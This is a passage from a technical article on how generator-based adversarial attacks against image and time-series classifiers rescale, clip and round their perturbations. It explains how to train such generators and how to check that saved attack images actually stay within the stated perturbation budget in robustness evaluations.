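The functions also respond differently to small changes in the raw output. Any Euclidean projection onto a norm ball is non-expansive, meaning that two projected vectors are never further apart than the raw ones. *Accelerated Projected Gradient Method for Linear Inverse Problems with Sparsity Constraints* proves this for L_1. Radial rescaling under L_∞ lacks this property. Suppose all 150,528 entries of a raw output are 10 and one of them rises to 11. Clipping returns the same perturbation. Radial rescaling multiplies everything by 10/11, so every other entry drops to about 9.1 and the perturbation moves by an L_2 distance of about 353 for a raw change of 1. This sensitivity also affects the gradients in training.

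### One very large entry

Suppose one entry of a 224 × 224 colour output is 100 and all the others are 4 or −4. To meet an L_∞ budget of 10, radial rescaling multiplies every entry by 0.1. The large entry becomes 10 and the others become 0.4 or −0.4, which round to zero in whole grey levels. Clipping also reduces the large entry to 10, but leaves the others unchanged.

| | Largest entry | Other entries | L_2 norm | After rounding |
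|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 100 | 4 | 1,555 | |
| Radial rescaling | 10 | 0.4 | 156 | one entry changed |
| Clipping | 10 | 4 | 1,552 | every entry changed |

Both perturbations have an L_∞ norm of exactly 10, so a norm check would pass both without distinguishing them. After rounding, though, one changes only a single colour channel of a single pixel. If the classifier resisted that perturbation, the test would show very little about robustness at a budget of 10.

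At this budget, rounding zeroes every entry whose raw size is less than a twentieth of the largest, because its rescaled size is below 0.5. In general the cutoff is 1/(2ε) of the largest entry, with ε in grey levels, so rounding removes more entries at smaller budgets. At ε = 2, it zeroes every entry smaller than a quarter of the largest.

A well-trained generator can avoid the problem. If all entries of r have the same absolute value, radial rescaling and clipping return the same perturbation, and Poursaeed and colleagues' L_∞ perturbations use the largest permitted change at each pixel. The problem is more likely with a poorly trained generator, or with an image-dependent one given a photograph unlike its training images. Comparing the final perturbation's mean absolute entry with ε will reveal the problem. In the example, the mean is 0.4 after radial rescaling and 4 after clipping.

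Under L_2, the same raw output has a norm of 1,555, which is within the budget of 2,000. Radial rescaling therefore does not alter it, and the change of 100 stays in full.

### Per image, per batch or per channel

Generators process images in batches, but radial rescaling needs a separate norm for each image. IRT SystemX's clip_eta takes the norm over all dimensions except the batch dimension. Taking the norm over the whole batch gives a different attack. For 16 perturbations, each with a raw L_2 norm of 5,000, the joint norm is 20,000. Rescaling that to a budget of 2,000 multiplies every entry by 0.1 and leaves each perturbation with a norm of 500, a quarter of its budget. Under L_∞, the largest entry anywhere in the batch sets the factor for all the images. With a budget of 10, if one output peaks at 100 and another at 20, the second is rescaled to a peak of 2 instead of 10.

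This mistake never exceeds the budget, so a norm check won't catch it. But it makes an image's perturbation depend on the other images in its batch, and the attack will appear stronger when rerun with smaller batches. Clipping and tanh avoid the issue because they treat each entry separately. A universal perturbation also avoids it because there is only one perturbation to rescale.

Scaling each colour channel by its own factor stays within an L_∞ budget and keeps a very large entry in one channel from shrinking the others, but it changes the colour of the pattern. Suppose the budget is 10 and the largest entries are 40 in red, 10 in green and 5 in blue, all at the same pixel. One factor for the whole image turns (40, 10, 5) into (10, 2.5, 1.25), which is still mostly red. Separate factors capped at 1 give (10, 10, 5), which is closer to yellow, and scaling each channel exactly to the budget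 gives (10, 10, 10), which is grey.

Under L_2, scaling each channel separately can make the whole perturbation exceed the budget. If the budget is 2,000 and each of three channels has a norm of 2,000, their joint norm is 2,000 · √3, or about 3,464. A per-channel limit would have to be about 1,155 to guarantee that the whole perturbation stays within the budget. Under L_1, the joint norm can reach three times the budget.

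The channels may need different thresholds if the model takes standardised inputs, where each channel's mean is subtracted and the result is divided by the channel's standard deviation. If the standard deviations are 0.229 for red and 0.224 for green on the 0 to 1 scale, 10 grey levels correspond to 0.171 in red and 0.175 in green. An attacker who rescales in these units with one threshold will be slightly over the budget in one channel or under it in the other. Rescaling in grey levels and standardising afterwards is simpler. The proposed change to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox allows a separate radius for each image and, in a special case, a separate bound for each entry. If a list of thresholds could mean either, it is read as bounds on entries.

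### Smoothing before clipping

Naseer and colleagues sometimes smooth the raw output before clipping it. They replace each entry with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours in a 3 × 3 square, using Gaussian weights with standard deviation 1.

The order of smoothing and clipping matters. For example, a row of the raw output might have stripes two pixels wide, alternating between 30 and −30. Along a row, the smoothing weights are about 0.45 for the pixel and 0.27 for each neighbour. Every pixel has one neighbour of its own sign and one of the opposite sign, whose contributions cancel, so smoothing reduces 30 to 13.6. Clipping to a budget of 10 then leaves stripes at the full 10. If clipping comes first, it reduces the stripes to 10, and smoothing then reduces them to 4.5. Both results meet the budget, since an average of values between −10 and 10 stays in that range, but smoothing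 last leaves more than half of the budget unused.

Smoothing also helps radial rescaling when the output has a single large entry. If the entry of 100 has neighbours of 4, the 3 × 3 average reduces it to about 24. The other entries then keep 1.7 grey levels after rescaling, which rounds to 2.

In Naseer and colleagues' design, the raw output is an image, so smoothing blurs the whole image and not just the perturbation. Even if the generator copied the photograph perfectly, smoothing would create a perturbation at every sharp edge.

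They trained generators against Inception-v3 on either paintings or ImageNet photographs, then used them to attack other models at an L_∞ budget of 16. The table gives success rates on 1,000 images, averaged over three ordinarily trained models and three adversarially trained ones.

| Training images | Smoothing | Ordinarily trained models | Adversarially trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | no | 99.5% | 69.6% |
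| Paintings | yes | 96.6% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | no | 98.2% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | yes | 92.6% | 75.3% |

Smoothing makes the attack 3 to 6 points weaker on ordinary models and 12 to 25 points stronger on adversarially trained ones. Perturbations from early in the generator's training were smoother and worked better against adversarially trained models, while later ones worked better against ordinary models. Naseer and colleagues conclude from this change over training that the two kinds of model rely on different features. They also tested smoothing with a generator trained on comics, but its three smoothed results on adversarially trained models are identical to those of a rival attack in the same table, so a copying error seems likely.

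The benefit of smoothing depends on the budget. In another test, on 5,000 images, smoothing the output of the paintings generator raised the error rate of the adversarially trained models by 9 to 14 points at a budget of 16, but by only 1 to 4 points at 32. Larger smoothing windows made the attack weaker on both kinds of model.

### What speaks for each function

No experiment described so far varies only the rescaling, so the case for one function over another rests mainly on the geometry. The closest comparison is between two generators of universal perturbations at an L_∞ budget of 10. Mopuri and colleagues, who used tanh, averaged a fooling rate of 77.6% on VGG-16 and 83.8% on VGG-19. Poursaeed and colleagues, who used radial rescaling, reached 83.7% and 80.1%. Each generator did better on one network, and the two also differ in architecture and loss.

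Parts of the training other than the rescaling can also greatly affect the fooling rate. When Nakka and Salzmann ran Poursaeed and colleagues' image-dependent attack as a baseline, it fooled VGG-16 on 99.9% of images at a budget of 10, compared with 80.8% in the original paper. The training setup and the rescaling could each account for part of the difference, so a low fooling rate from an old generator is poor evidence for or against its rescaling function.

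For an L_2 budget, capped radial rescaling is the clear choice because it is the projection onto the norm ball, preserves the pattern, and does not enlarge a perturbation that the generator made small. Exact rescaling is better for an experiment that needs every perturbation to have the same norm, such as a comparison of how visible different patterns are, but the code then has to handle a raw output of zero separately.

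For L_∞, clipping is the best default for an attacker who wants to use the budget. It acts on each entry separately, so a few extreme entries don't shrink the rest, and the other examples in the batch have no effect. Its main drawback is that clipped entries pass no gradient back to the generator during training. Tanh is a good choice for the last layer because it is smooth and guarantees the bound, but it gets close to the full budget only for large raw values.

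Radial rescaling under L_∞ is suited to studying one pattern at several thresholds. If the raw output's L_∞ norm exceeds both budgets, the perturbation at ε = 5 is half the perturbation at ε = 10. Clipping changes the perturbation's shape as well as its size. The worked vector becomes (10, −6, 3, 0) at ε = 10 and (5, −5, 3, 0) at ε = 5, so a drop in the fooling rate could come from the change in shape or the change in size.

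Under L_1, soft-thresholding gives the nearest allowed perturbation and concentrates it on fewer entries, which suits an attacker who can change only a few pixels. Radial rescaling keeps the perturbation's pattern but leaves many small changes that rounding may erase.

A paper should give the formula for whichever function the attacker uses, because the term "fixed norm" is ambiguous. Poursaeed and colleagues use it to mean radial rescaling, while Naseer and colleagues use it to mean clipping, and neither function sets the norm to a fixed value.

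## Training a generator through the rescaling step

The choice of rescaling function also affects what the generator learns. During training, the loss depends on the raw output r only through the perturbation δ, so the gradient used to update the generator's weights includes the derivative of the rescaling function as a factor. Where that derivative is zero, r contributes nothing to the update, however weak the attack is.

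Let u be the change in δ that would lower the generator's loss fastest, which is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to δ. The chain rule turns u into a correction v for the raw output:

$$v_j=\sum_i u_i\,\frac{\partial\delta_i}{\partial r_j}$$

### What each function passes back

Take exact L_2 rescaling first, δ = εr/‖r‖_2. The derivative of ‖r‖_2 with respect to r_j is r_j/‖r‖_2, so the quotient rule gives

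$$v=\frac{\epsilon}{\|r\|_2}\left(u-\frac{u\cdot r}{\|r\|_2^2}\,r\right)$$

The bracketed term is u with its component along r, the direction of δ, removed. Changing the length of r would not change δ, so the generator learns only the perturbation's direction. The capped version does the same outside the norm ball. Inside the ball, it leaves r unchanged, so v = u and the generator can also learn the perturbation's size.

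Under L_∞, let r_m be the entry with the largest absolute value. Then δ_i = εr_i/|r_m|, and

$$v_i=\frac{\epsilon}{|r_m|}\,u_i\ \ (i\ne m),\qquad v_m=-\frac{\epsilon}{|r_m|}\sum_{i\ne m}u_i\,\frac{r_i}{r_m}$$

The largest entry gets no correction from its own pixel, because δ_m is ε or −ε however large the entry is. Its correction comes from the other pixels, whose perturbations shrink when the entry grows. If several entries tie for the largest, the derivative is undefined, and the software has to pick one of them or split the correction among them.

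The other functions treat each entry separately. Clipping passes u_i unchanged if |r_i| is below ε and blocks it if |r_i| is above ε. With ε · tanh(r_i), u_i is multiplied by ε(1 − tanh²(r_i)), which falls towards zero as |r_i| grows. The sign function passes nothing because it is flat everywhere except for a jump at zero.

The table shows the correction that reaches r = (24, −6, 3, 0) when ε is 10 and u = (1, 1, 1, 1). This value of u means that the loss would fall if any entry of δ rose.

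| Function | Correction to r |
|---|---|
| L_2 rescaling | (0.08, 0.48, 0.36, 0.40) |
| L_∞ rescaling | (0.05, 0.42, 0.42, 0.42) |
| Clipping | (0, 1, 1, 1) |
| 10 · tanh(r/10) | (0.03, 0.71, 0.92, 1) |
| 10 · tanh(r) | (0, 0.0002, 0.10, 10) |
| 10 · sign(r) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

Both radial corrections are perpendicular to r. A step at right angles to a vector always lengthens it slightly, so the raw norm tends to rise slowly during training. As it rises, the factor ε/‖r‖ shrinks and weakens the corrections. With an L_2 budget of 2,000, the factor is 0.4 at a raw norm of 5,000 and 0.04 at 50,000. In a training log, the raw norm keeps rising while the gradients shrink and the fooling rate stalls. Optimisers such as Adam, which divide each step by the recent size of the gradient, hide much of the effect.

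Training through L_∞ rescaling can repair the fault described earlier, in which one entry of 100 shrinks all the others from 4 to 0.4, but only once the generator has most of the signs right. Suppose each of the other 150,527 entries has the right sign and would lower the loss equally by growing. Their corrections add up at the large entry, which is pushed down about 6,000 times as strongly as any one of them is pushed up. If their signs are no better than chance, most of the terms cancel, so the correction to the large entry is typically only about 16 times as strong as the correction to any other entry, and it may point either way.

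### Treating the norm as a constant

Some code treats the norm as a constant in the backward pass, so the correction becomes v = (ε/‖r‖)u under either norm. In the worked example, the correction to each of the four entries is 0.40 under L_2 and 0.42 under L_∞.

Under L_2 this does little harm, because the extra part of the correction lies along r and the next rescaling removes its effect on δ. The extra part only makes the raw norm change faster, usually upwards, because training rewards the generator for lengthening a perturbation that the rescaling will shorten again.

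Under L_∞, blocking the gradient through the norm removes the correction for an oversized entry. The entry of 100 is then updated only for its effect on its own pixel, not for how much it shrinks the other 150,527 entries. If changing that pixel helps the attack, the entry grows further. During training, the largest raw entry keeps rising while the mean absolute entry of δ falls further below ε. Anyone who rescales under L_∞ should therefore let the gradient pass through the norm.

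### Entries stuck at the limit

Clipping can keep a generator from learning if its raw outputs start out much larger than the budget. For example, if the raw entries are initially normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the 0 to 1 scale, and the budget is 10/255, only about 3% of them lie within the limit and the rest pass no gradient. Initializing the last layer with much smaller weights solves this. Using ε · tanh(r) instead of clipping also helps, because about two thirds of the raw entries r lie between −1 and 1, where the derivative is at least 42% of its maximum.

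Later in training, a flat loss with nearly every entry at the limit can mean either that the generator has finished learning or that it is stuck. For a linear score, the best L_∞ attack has every entry at the limit, so the gradient may be missing only because the generator has found that attack. But an entry at the limit with the wrong sign also gets no gradient, and it can change only if gradients from other pixels or images change the generator's weights. To check, the attacker can compute u at the clipped perturbation and count the entries at the limit whose sign is opposite to that of u_i. A high count means that training is stuck.

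These derivatives resemble the rules for an ideal attack in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* (Haldar and Song, 2023). The attack follows the gradient of the classifier's loss away from the image. Once it reaches the surface of an L_2 ball, it drops the component of the gradient at right angles to the surface, as L_2 rescaling does. It stops where the gradient points straight out of the ball. Under L_∞, it drops the gradient of each entry that has reached its limit. Taken literally, this rule shares clipping's weakness, because an entry stays at the limit even if its gradient later reverses. PGD avoids this problem by taking the step first and clipping afterwards, so an entry can move back from the limit.

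Haldar and Song also trained generators on two-dimensional toy data, with a budget of 0.2. They normalised the output and multiplied it by a learned factor between 0 and 1, so the network could learn a size as well as a direction. Under L_2, the learned perturbations pointed almost exactly along the gradient. Under L_∞, they pointed only along the diagonals, with both entries equal in magnitude, as the linear theory predicts. Training through the constraint found the right shapes, which is encouraging, but a perturbation with two entries is a far easier case than one with 150,528.

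### A budget that grows during training

Hayes and Danezis multiply the raw output r by a factor ω of at most ε/‖r‖_p. They start with ω at about a tenth of this maximum and raise it whenever the training loss stops falling. The first perturbations therefore change pixel values by at most about 1 grey level under an L_∞ budget of 10 grey levels, and have a norm of about 200 under an L_2 budget of 2,000.

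Starting with a small budget probably helps because a network is closer to linear over a short distance, so early gradients are a better guide to which direction works. The generator can then refine that direction as the budget grows. However, Hayes and Danezis do not compare the schedule with a fixed factor, so its benefit is unproven.

The loss is the sum of a classification term and a norm penalty. The classification term is the log-probability of the class the model originally predicted, minus the largest log-probability of any other class. It stops falling once the model's prediction changes. The norm penalty is 4 times the norm of the scaled perturbation. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the penalty at full budget is about 0.16 under L_∞ and 31 under L_2, so the same weight of 4 gives a much larger penalty under L_2.

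The effect of this penalty depends on how the code sets ω. If the code recomputes ω from the norm of every raw output, the scaled perturbation always has the norm set by the schedule, so the penalty is a constant that no change to the generator can reduce. If ω stays fixed between increases, a smaller raw output gives a smaller perturbation, and the penalty works as intended. Anyone reimplementing the method should check how ω is set before tuning the penalty's weight.

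Hayes and Danezis contrast their method with that of Poursaeed and colleagues, who rely on the rescaling alone. For L_∞ attacks on VGG-19, they list 84.6% for their own generator and 80.1% for the other. This gap is weak evidence for the schedule or the penalty, because the generators, loss functions and metrics also differ. The first figure is an error rate, which includes the 29% of images that VGG-19 misclassifies without any attack, while the second is a fooling rate.

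### A penalty in place of a limit

AdvGAN, introduced by Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, has no rescaling step in its training objective. Its generator G outputs a perturbation, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell perturbed images from real ones. The generator's loss is

$$L=L_{adv}+\alpha L_{GAN}+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\max\big(0,\ \|G(x)\|_2-c\big)$$

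L_adv is low when the attack works, L_GAN is low when the discriminator classifies perturbed images as real, and c is a user-chosen bound on the perturbation's norm. The last term, a hinge penalty, is zero when the norm is at most c and grows in proportion to any excess.

Such a bound is soft, because the generator can break it when doing so lowers the total loss. Suppose c is 2 and the perturbations for four images have norms of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 4. The average norm, 1.75, is within the bound, but the fourth perturbation is twice as large as c allows. Its excess of 2 adds a penalty of 2β. Suppose also that shrinking it to norm 2 would raise its attack loss from 0.1 to 3. With β = 1, leaving it alone gives a loss of 0.1 + 2 = 2.1, which is less than 3, so the generator does better by breaking the bound. With β = 2, leaving it alone gives a loss of 4.1, so shrinking it is better. The threshold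 for this image is β = 1.45, but another image would have a different threshold, and nobody knows the highest one in advance. Haldar and Song likewise note that the penalty approximates a hard limit only if its coefficient is large.

Even a large β does not guarantee that the trained generator's perturbations will stay within the budget. The penalty affects the generator's weights through the training images, and nothing limits the size of the output for a new photograph.

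AdvGAN's penalty also uses a different norm from its tests. Xiao and colleagues penalise the L_2 norm but compare attacks under L_∞ bounds of 0.3 on MNIST and 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10. Changing all 784 entries of an MNIST image by 0.3 gives an L_2 norm of 8.4. Changing just 70 pixels from black to white gives nearly the same norm, so no value of c near 8.4 can enforce the L_∞ bound. A hard limit therefore has to be applied separately, and if it is applied only after training, the generator has not learned to account for it.

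The hinge has an advantage over a plain norm penalty, which grows with every increase in size and so pushes the generator to produce perturbations smaller than the budget allows. On MNIST, with perturbations bounded by 0.3, Xiao and colleagues measured a success rate of 86.2% for the attack loss plus a plain L_2 penalty. Replacing the plain penalty with the hinge raised the rate to 91.1%, and the full loss with the discriminator reached 98.3%. The gain from the hinge is in the expected direction, though the comparison covers only one simple dataset.

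Later users found AdvGAN's perturbations hard to control. Zhang and colleagues report that they grew rapidly when the generator was applied repeatedly, and Xie, Wu and He (2024), in *NODE-AdvGAN*, also report excessive perturbations. Zhang and colleagues added two more penalties, one on the L_2 norm of each new step and one on the total L_2 distance from the original image. These penalties are also soft, and adjusting their weights seems to be a poor way to set the perturbation size. With ε at 20, doubling the weight from 0.5 to 1 changed the three measured perturbation rates by less than 1%, for example from 12.56 to 12.45. With ε at 16, raising it from 0.8 to 1 lowered one rate and raised two. This evidence is weak, since the rates may be similar because Zhang and colleagues wanted to compare attacks of similar size.

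A hard limit during both training and use is better than a penalty for measuring robustness at a stated budget. A penalty is useful within that limit when the attacker also wants perturbations smaller than the budget allows.

### Training with tanh and attacking with sign

*GENADA*, the time-series attack from August 2026, uses ε · tanh(G(x)) during training because tanh is smooth and lets gradients through. After training, it uses ε · sign(G(x)), which turns every nonzero raw value into exactly ε or −ε.

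Switching from tanh to sign after training can help or hurt the attack. Suppose the raw output is (2, −0.1, 0.05) and every weight of a linear score has an absolute value of 1. With tanh, the perturbation is about (0.96ε, −0.10ε, 0.05ε). If all three signs are right, the attack gains 1.11ε with tanh and 3ε with sign. If the signs of the two small entries are wrong, it still gains 0.81ε with tanh but loses ε with sign. Those entries may be small because they hardly mattered or because larger ones would have weakened the attack, and sign raises them to magnitude ε in either case. If nearly every entry of the tanh perturbation is already close to ε or −ε by the end of training, the switch changes very little. An attacker can check this by computing the mean of |tanh(G(x))|, which would be close to 1.

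The experiments used three two-class datasets and a budget between 0.3 and 0.4 on normalised data. The targets were a recurrent network (LSTM), a transformer (PatchTST) and a convolutional network (ResCNN). The table gives fooling rates. Iterative FGSM takes ten gradient steps, and iterative GENADA applies its generator repeatedly, using a share of the budget at each step.

| Dataset | Target | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | GENADA | Iterative GENADA |
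|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | LSTM | 36.1% | 11.3% | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| PowerCons | PatchTST | 38.2% | 67.4% | 66.1% | 57.2% |
| PowerCons | ResCNN | 38.2% | 88.7% | 45.6% | 74.4% |
| GunPoint | LSTM | 53.3% | 82.0% | 71.3% | 77.3% |
| GunPoint | PatchTST | 87.6% | 96.9% | 77.3% | 90.7% |
| GunPoint | ResCNN | 6.4% | 98.9% | 87.3% | 77.3% |
| Strawberry | LSTM | 82.4% | 87.3% | 78.9% | 75.7% |
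| Strawberry | PatchTST | 62.9% | 89.3% | 95.1% | 90.0% |
| Strawberry | ResCNN | 22.7% | 96.9% | 97.3% | 53.0% |

On average, GENADA fools the target on 70.8% of the series, against 79.9% for iterative FGSM and 47.5% for FGSM. It beats iterative FGSM in three of the nine rows. GENADA's figures are somewhat inflated because each is the best result among several generator architectures, whereas the gradient attacks have no architecture to select. In the first row, iterative FGSM does worse than FGSM, although ten gradient steps should not do worse than one. Gradients are therefore probably unreliable on that LSTM, and GENADA's lead over iterative FGSM there is little evidence that the generator is the stronger attack.

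The paper does not run the same trained generator with both tanh and sign, so the table cannot show whether the switch helped.

A second version of GENADA gives a clearer reason to avoid the switch. Its generator has no access to the target's gradients and learns to copy perturbations already computed by iterative FGSM. Those perturbations contain intermediate values. For example, an entry that moves up in seven of ten steps of size ε/10 and down in the other three ends at 0.4ε. A generator that ends in a sign function could only output ε or −ε, so this version keeps tanh in both training and use. Using the same function in both stages is the safer default whenever the size of each entry carries information.

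### Using a generator at another budget

Once a generator is trained, ε is easy to change in the formula. For a linear score, an optimal perturbation stays optimal when rescaled, because the best direction under L_2 and the best sign pattern under L_∞ are the same at every budget. Deep networks are nonlinear, so the best pattern at 16 grey levels may not be the best at 8.

Some generators cannot adapt to a change in budget. *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents SPARK, which makes a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text) describe one image as if it showed another. SPARK applies the same network four times, adds up the results and passes the sum through ε · tanh. The network receives its current perturbation only as a fraction of ε, so its input does not distinguish a budget of 8 from one of 16. Halving ε after training would therefore halve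 the perturbation without changing its pattern, even if another pattern would work better at the smaller budget.

Xie and colleagues clip the generator's output at one limit during training and at another in the final attack. They report that perturbations learned under a small limit stay effective under a larger one, and that choosing the training limit well makes the attack transfer better to other models. They suggest that a tight limit forces the generator to learn features that many models share. But they choose the training limit by the attack's success rate on several target models, so testing on those same models would overstate how well the attack works on a model the attacker has never tried.

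Clipping also makes this kind of reuse unpredictable. Raising the limit from 5 to 10 changes the example perturbation from (5, −5, 3, 0) to (10, −6, 3, 0). The extra change comes from the parts of the raw output beyond 5, which received no gradient in training. If the first raw entry had been 5.1 instead of 24, the higher limit would have increased the first entry of the perturbation by only 0.1.

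With tanh, the training budget also changes the shape of the perturbation. Suppose the copying version of GENADA has to copy an entry of 0.12, and its output is rescaled to a budget of 0.3 after training. If it was also trained with a budget of 0.3, it can reproduce 0.12 exactly. If it was trained with a smaller budget, such as 0.1, it cannot reach 0.12, so the raw value grows until tanh is close to 1. The entry then becomes about 0.3 after rescaling, which pushes the perturbation towards a sign pattern. If it was trained with a larger budget, such as 0.6, it needs a tanh of only 0.2, so the entry becomes 0.06 after rescaling and much of the budget is unused.

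The evidence is thin because it comes from a single study of AdvGAN-style generators. For a robustness curve, the attacker should train a separate generator at each threshold. A curve from one rescaled generator gives valid lower bounds on the fooling rate, because every perturbation is within its budget. But the bounds are likely to be loosest far from the threshold used in training, and part of the curve's shape would then come from the attack rather than the model under test.

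## Checking and reporting the budget actually used

A rescaling function guarantees only that the perturbation is within the budget at the function's output. The attacker then adds the perturbation to the image, clips the sum to valid pixel values, rounds it and saves it. Each of these steps can change the norm. The budget an attack used is therefore the norm of the realised perturbation, which is the saved image minus the original.

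### From the rescaling step to the saved file

Suppose the L_∞ budget is 0.03 on the 0 to 1 scale, or 7.65 grey levels, and four entries of the original image are 250, 120, 80 and 3.

| Stage | Change to the four entries | L_∞ norm | L_2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| After rescaling | (7.65, −7.65, 0.4, −7.65) | 7.65 | 13.3 |
| After range clipping | (5, −7.65, 0.4, −3) | 7.65 | 9.6 |
| After rounding | (5, −8, 0, −3) | 8 | 9.9 |

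Range clipping cuts the first sum, 257.65, to 255 and raises the last, −4.65, to 0. Clipping never enlarges a change, because the original entry is already a valid value. The L_∞ norm usually stays the same, since one full-sized change away from the ends of the range is enough to keep it. The L_2 norm falls by an amount that depends on the photograph, even for a universal perturbation. For example, if a pattern of random signs at 10 grey levels is added to a 224 × 224 photograph where 30% of the entries are already 255, clipping removes half of the changes to those entries and lowers the L_2 norm from 3,880 to about 3,577. On an image of pure black and white, the norm would drop by 29%.

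Concentrated perturbations can lose much more of their norm to range clipping. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) avoid this loss in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* by projecting onto the L_1 ball and the valid pixel range in a single step. They soft-threshold each entry by λ, clip it to the room left at that pixel, and choose λ so that the result stays within the budget. For the raw output (24, −6, 3, 0), an L_1 budget of 20 and a first pixel at 250, ordinary projection gives (19, −1, 0, 0), which range clipping reduces to (5, −1, 0, 0), with a norm of 6. The joint projection gives (5, −6, 3, 0), with a norm of 14, if the other pixels have enough room.

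Rounding can enlarge a perturbation. The original's entries are whole numbers, so rounding the image has the same effect as rounding the perturbation. A change of 7.65 becomes 8, which is 4.6% over the budget. This cannot happen with an L_∞ budget of exactly 8 grey levels, because the whole numbers on either side of any allowed change are allowed too. Cutting off the decimals of the pixel value, which *DMS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists as another common method, can also exceed the budget. For example, 112.35 becomes 112, which is 8 below the original 120. Rounding the perturbation towards zero keeps it within the budget and shrinks each entry by less than one grey level.

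Under L_2, rounding acts roughly like added noise, and *Walking on the Edge* (2019) shows that it raises the expected norm. Noise spread evenly over an interval one grey level wide has a variance of 1/12, so a perturbation of norm ρ on an image with n pixel values has an expected squared norm of about ρ² + n/12 after rounding. On a 224 × 224 colour image, rounding raises a norm of 2,000 to about 2,003. A strict check at 2,000 would flag many of these images, so the attacker should rescale to about 1,996 before rounding or state a tolerance.

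The noise model fails for very small changes because rounding erases them. A change of 0.13 grey levels to every entry, roughly the smallest image-dependent perturbation estimated earlier for CaffeNet, would disappear when the image is saved as an 8-bit file. Carlini and Wagner found that rounding slightly weakened their attacks, whose perturbations were very small. They could always restore the attack by searching through whole-number images, changing one pixel value at a time. Zhu and colleagues round each fractional pixel value up or down according to the gradient of the loss. Both methods change the perturbation, so the attacker has to measure its norm afterwards.

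### Resizing, compression and blur

Resizing affects each norm differently. If the attacker doubles the width and height of an image by copying each pixel into a 2 × 2 square, the L_∞ norm of the perturbation stays the same, the L_2 norm doubles and the L_1 norm quadruples.

Shrinking an image by averaging 2 × 2 squares affects the norms differently depending on the perturbation's pattern. A uniform change of 10 keeps its L_∞ norm of 10, but its L_2 norm halves. A checkerboard of 10 and −10 cancels completely. If every pixel changes by 10 with a random sign, about one square in eight has four equal signs and keeps the full change of 10, while the L_2 norm drops to about a quarter of its original value.

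Resizing methods that use negative weights can produce a value larger than any of their inputs, which an ordinary average can't do. Bicubic interpolation, a common example, can compute a value midway between pixels with the weights −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16. Applied to changes of (−10, 10, 10, −10), this gives 12.5, so a perturbation that met an L_∞ budget of 10 before resizing exceeds it afterwards. The tester should measure the norm at the resolution where the budget applies, against an original resized by the same method.

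JPEG compression can make a perturbation smaller or larger. It splits the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a mix of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of that pattern's step size. Suppose the step is 40 and the original block contains none of a certain pattern. A perturbation that adds the pattern at strength 15 is rounded down to zero, while one that adds it at strength 25 is rounded up to 40. The steps are usually largest for the finest patterns, so fine noise is the most likely to disappear.

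Lossy compression such as JPEG alters the photograph, so the difference between the saved image and the original includes compression error as well as the perturbation. PNG files avoid this because their compression is lossless. If the experiment requires JPEG, the tester should also save the unperturbed image with the same settings and report how far that copy is from the original.

The same caution applies to attacks tested after blurring. In *Supplementary Material for Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues blurred images that their generator had attacked at an L_∞ budget of 16. With the strongest blur, 8.0% of the images were no longer misclassified, compared with 23.0% for an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method. The budget of 16 describes the images before the blur, and even a light blur alone can change a pixel's value by 70 grey levels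 at a sharp edge between black and white.

### Budgets in the model's input units

Standardised inputs, (x/255 − m)/s, are a common source of unit errors. Here m and s are the channel's mean and standard deviation on the 0 to 1 scale. The mean cancels in a difference, so a change of δ grey levels becomes δ/(255s). For a red channel with s = 0.229, a change of 10 grey levels becomes 0.171.

An attacker who forgets the division by s clips the standardised perturbation at 10/255, or 0.039. This allows only 0.039 × 0.229 × 255 = 2.3 grey levels. The attack then looks weak and the model looks robust, although the reported budget is 10. The reverse mistake is to convert the threshold to 0.171 and then apply it to an image on the 0 to 1 scale, which allows 44 grey levels.

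Range clipping can go wrong in the same way, with worse results. If the channel's mean is 0.485, standardised values from 0 to 1 correspond to pixel values from 124 to 182. Clipping standardised inputs to [0, 1] therefore raises every black pixel to 124 and lowers every white one to 182. The classifier may well fail on such an image, mainly because of the clipping rather than the perturbation.

For L_∞, separate thresholds for the three channels give exactly the right limit. For L_2, no single threshold does. A limit of ρ on the standardised perturbation means

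$$\frac{\|\delta_R\|_2^2}{s_R^2}+\frac{\|\delta_G\|_2^2}{s_G^2}+\frac{\|\delta_B\|_2^2}{s_B^2}\le(255\rho)^2$$

where δ_R, δ_G and δ_B are the parts of the perturbation in each channel, in grey levels. In pixel values this is an ellipsoid, which reaches 255ρs along each axis and so extends furthest in the channel with the largest deviation. If an attacker takes an L_2 budget of 2,000, divides it by 255 and applies the result to standardised inputs, a perturbation confined to red can have a norm of only 458, and one confined to green, with s = 0.224, only 448.

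With deviations this similar, the ellipsoid is nearly a sphere, and most of the error comes from its size. If the deviations were 0.2 and 0.3, the attacker could also change one channel by 50% more than the other. The simplest protection is to make standardisation the model's first layer, so that the attack works only with pixel values. Shirian and colleagues likewise define every limit and measurement on raw pixel values.

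### Checking the saved images

The check needs only the original images, the attacked images and the model.

1. Save each attacked image in a lossless 8-bit format such as PNG, and reload it.
2. Load the original, cropped and resized in the same way. Convert both images to floating-point numbers before subtracting, because in unsigned 8-bit arithmetic 98 − 100 gives 254.
3. Subtract the original and compute the norm separately for each image, over all pixels and channels.
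4. Count the images whose norm exceeds ε, state any tolerance, and score those images as failed attacks.
5. Report the largest, median and smallest norm, along with the mean absolute change per entry.
6. Run the model on the reloaded images and compute the fooling rate from its answers.

The average norm is not enough. Five images with L_∞ norms of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 15 have an average of 9, yet one of them breaks a budget of 10. The smallest norm and the mean absolute change reveal the opposite problem, an attack that leaves much of its budget unused. The measured values often point to the fault. At an L_∞ budget of 10 grey levels, typical signs are:

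| Largest change measured | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| 2 | threshold of 10/255 applied to standardised inputs |
| about 44 | converted threshold applied to an image on the 0 to 1 scale |
| about 124 | standardised inputs clipped to the range from 0 to 1 |
| 255 or just below | subtraction in unsigned 8-bit arithmetic |
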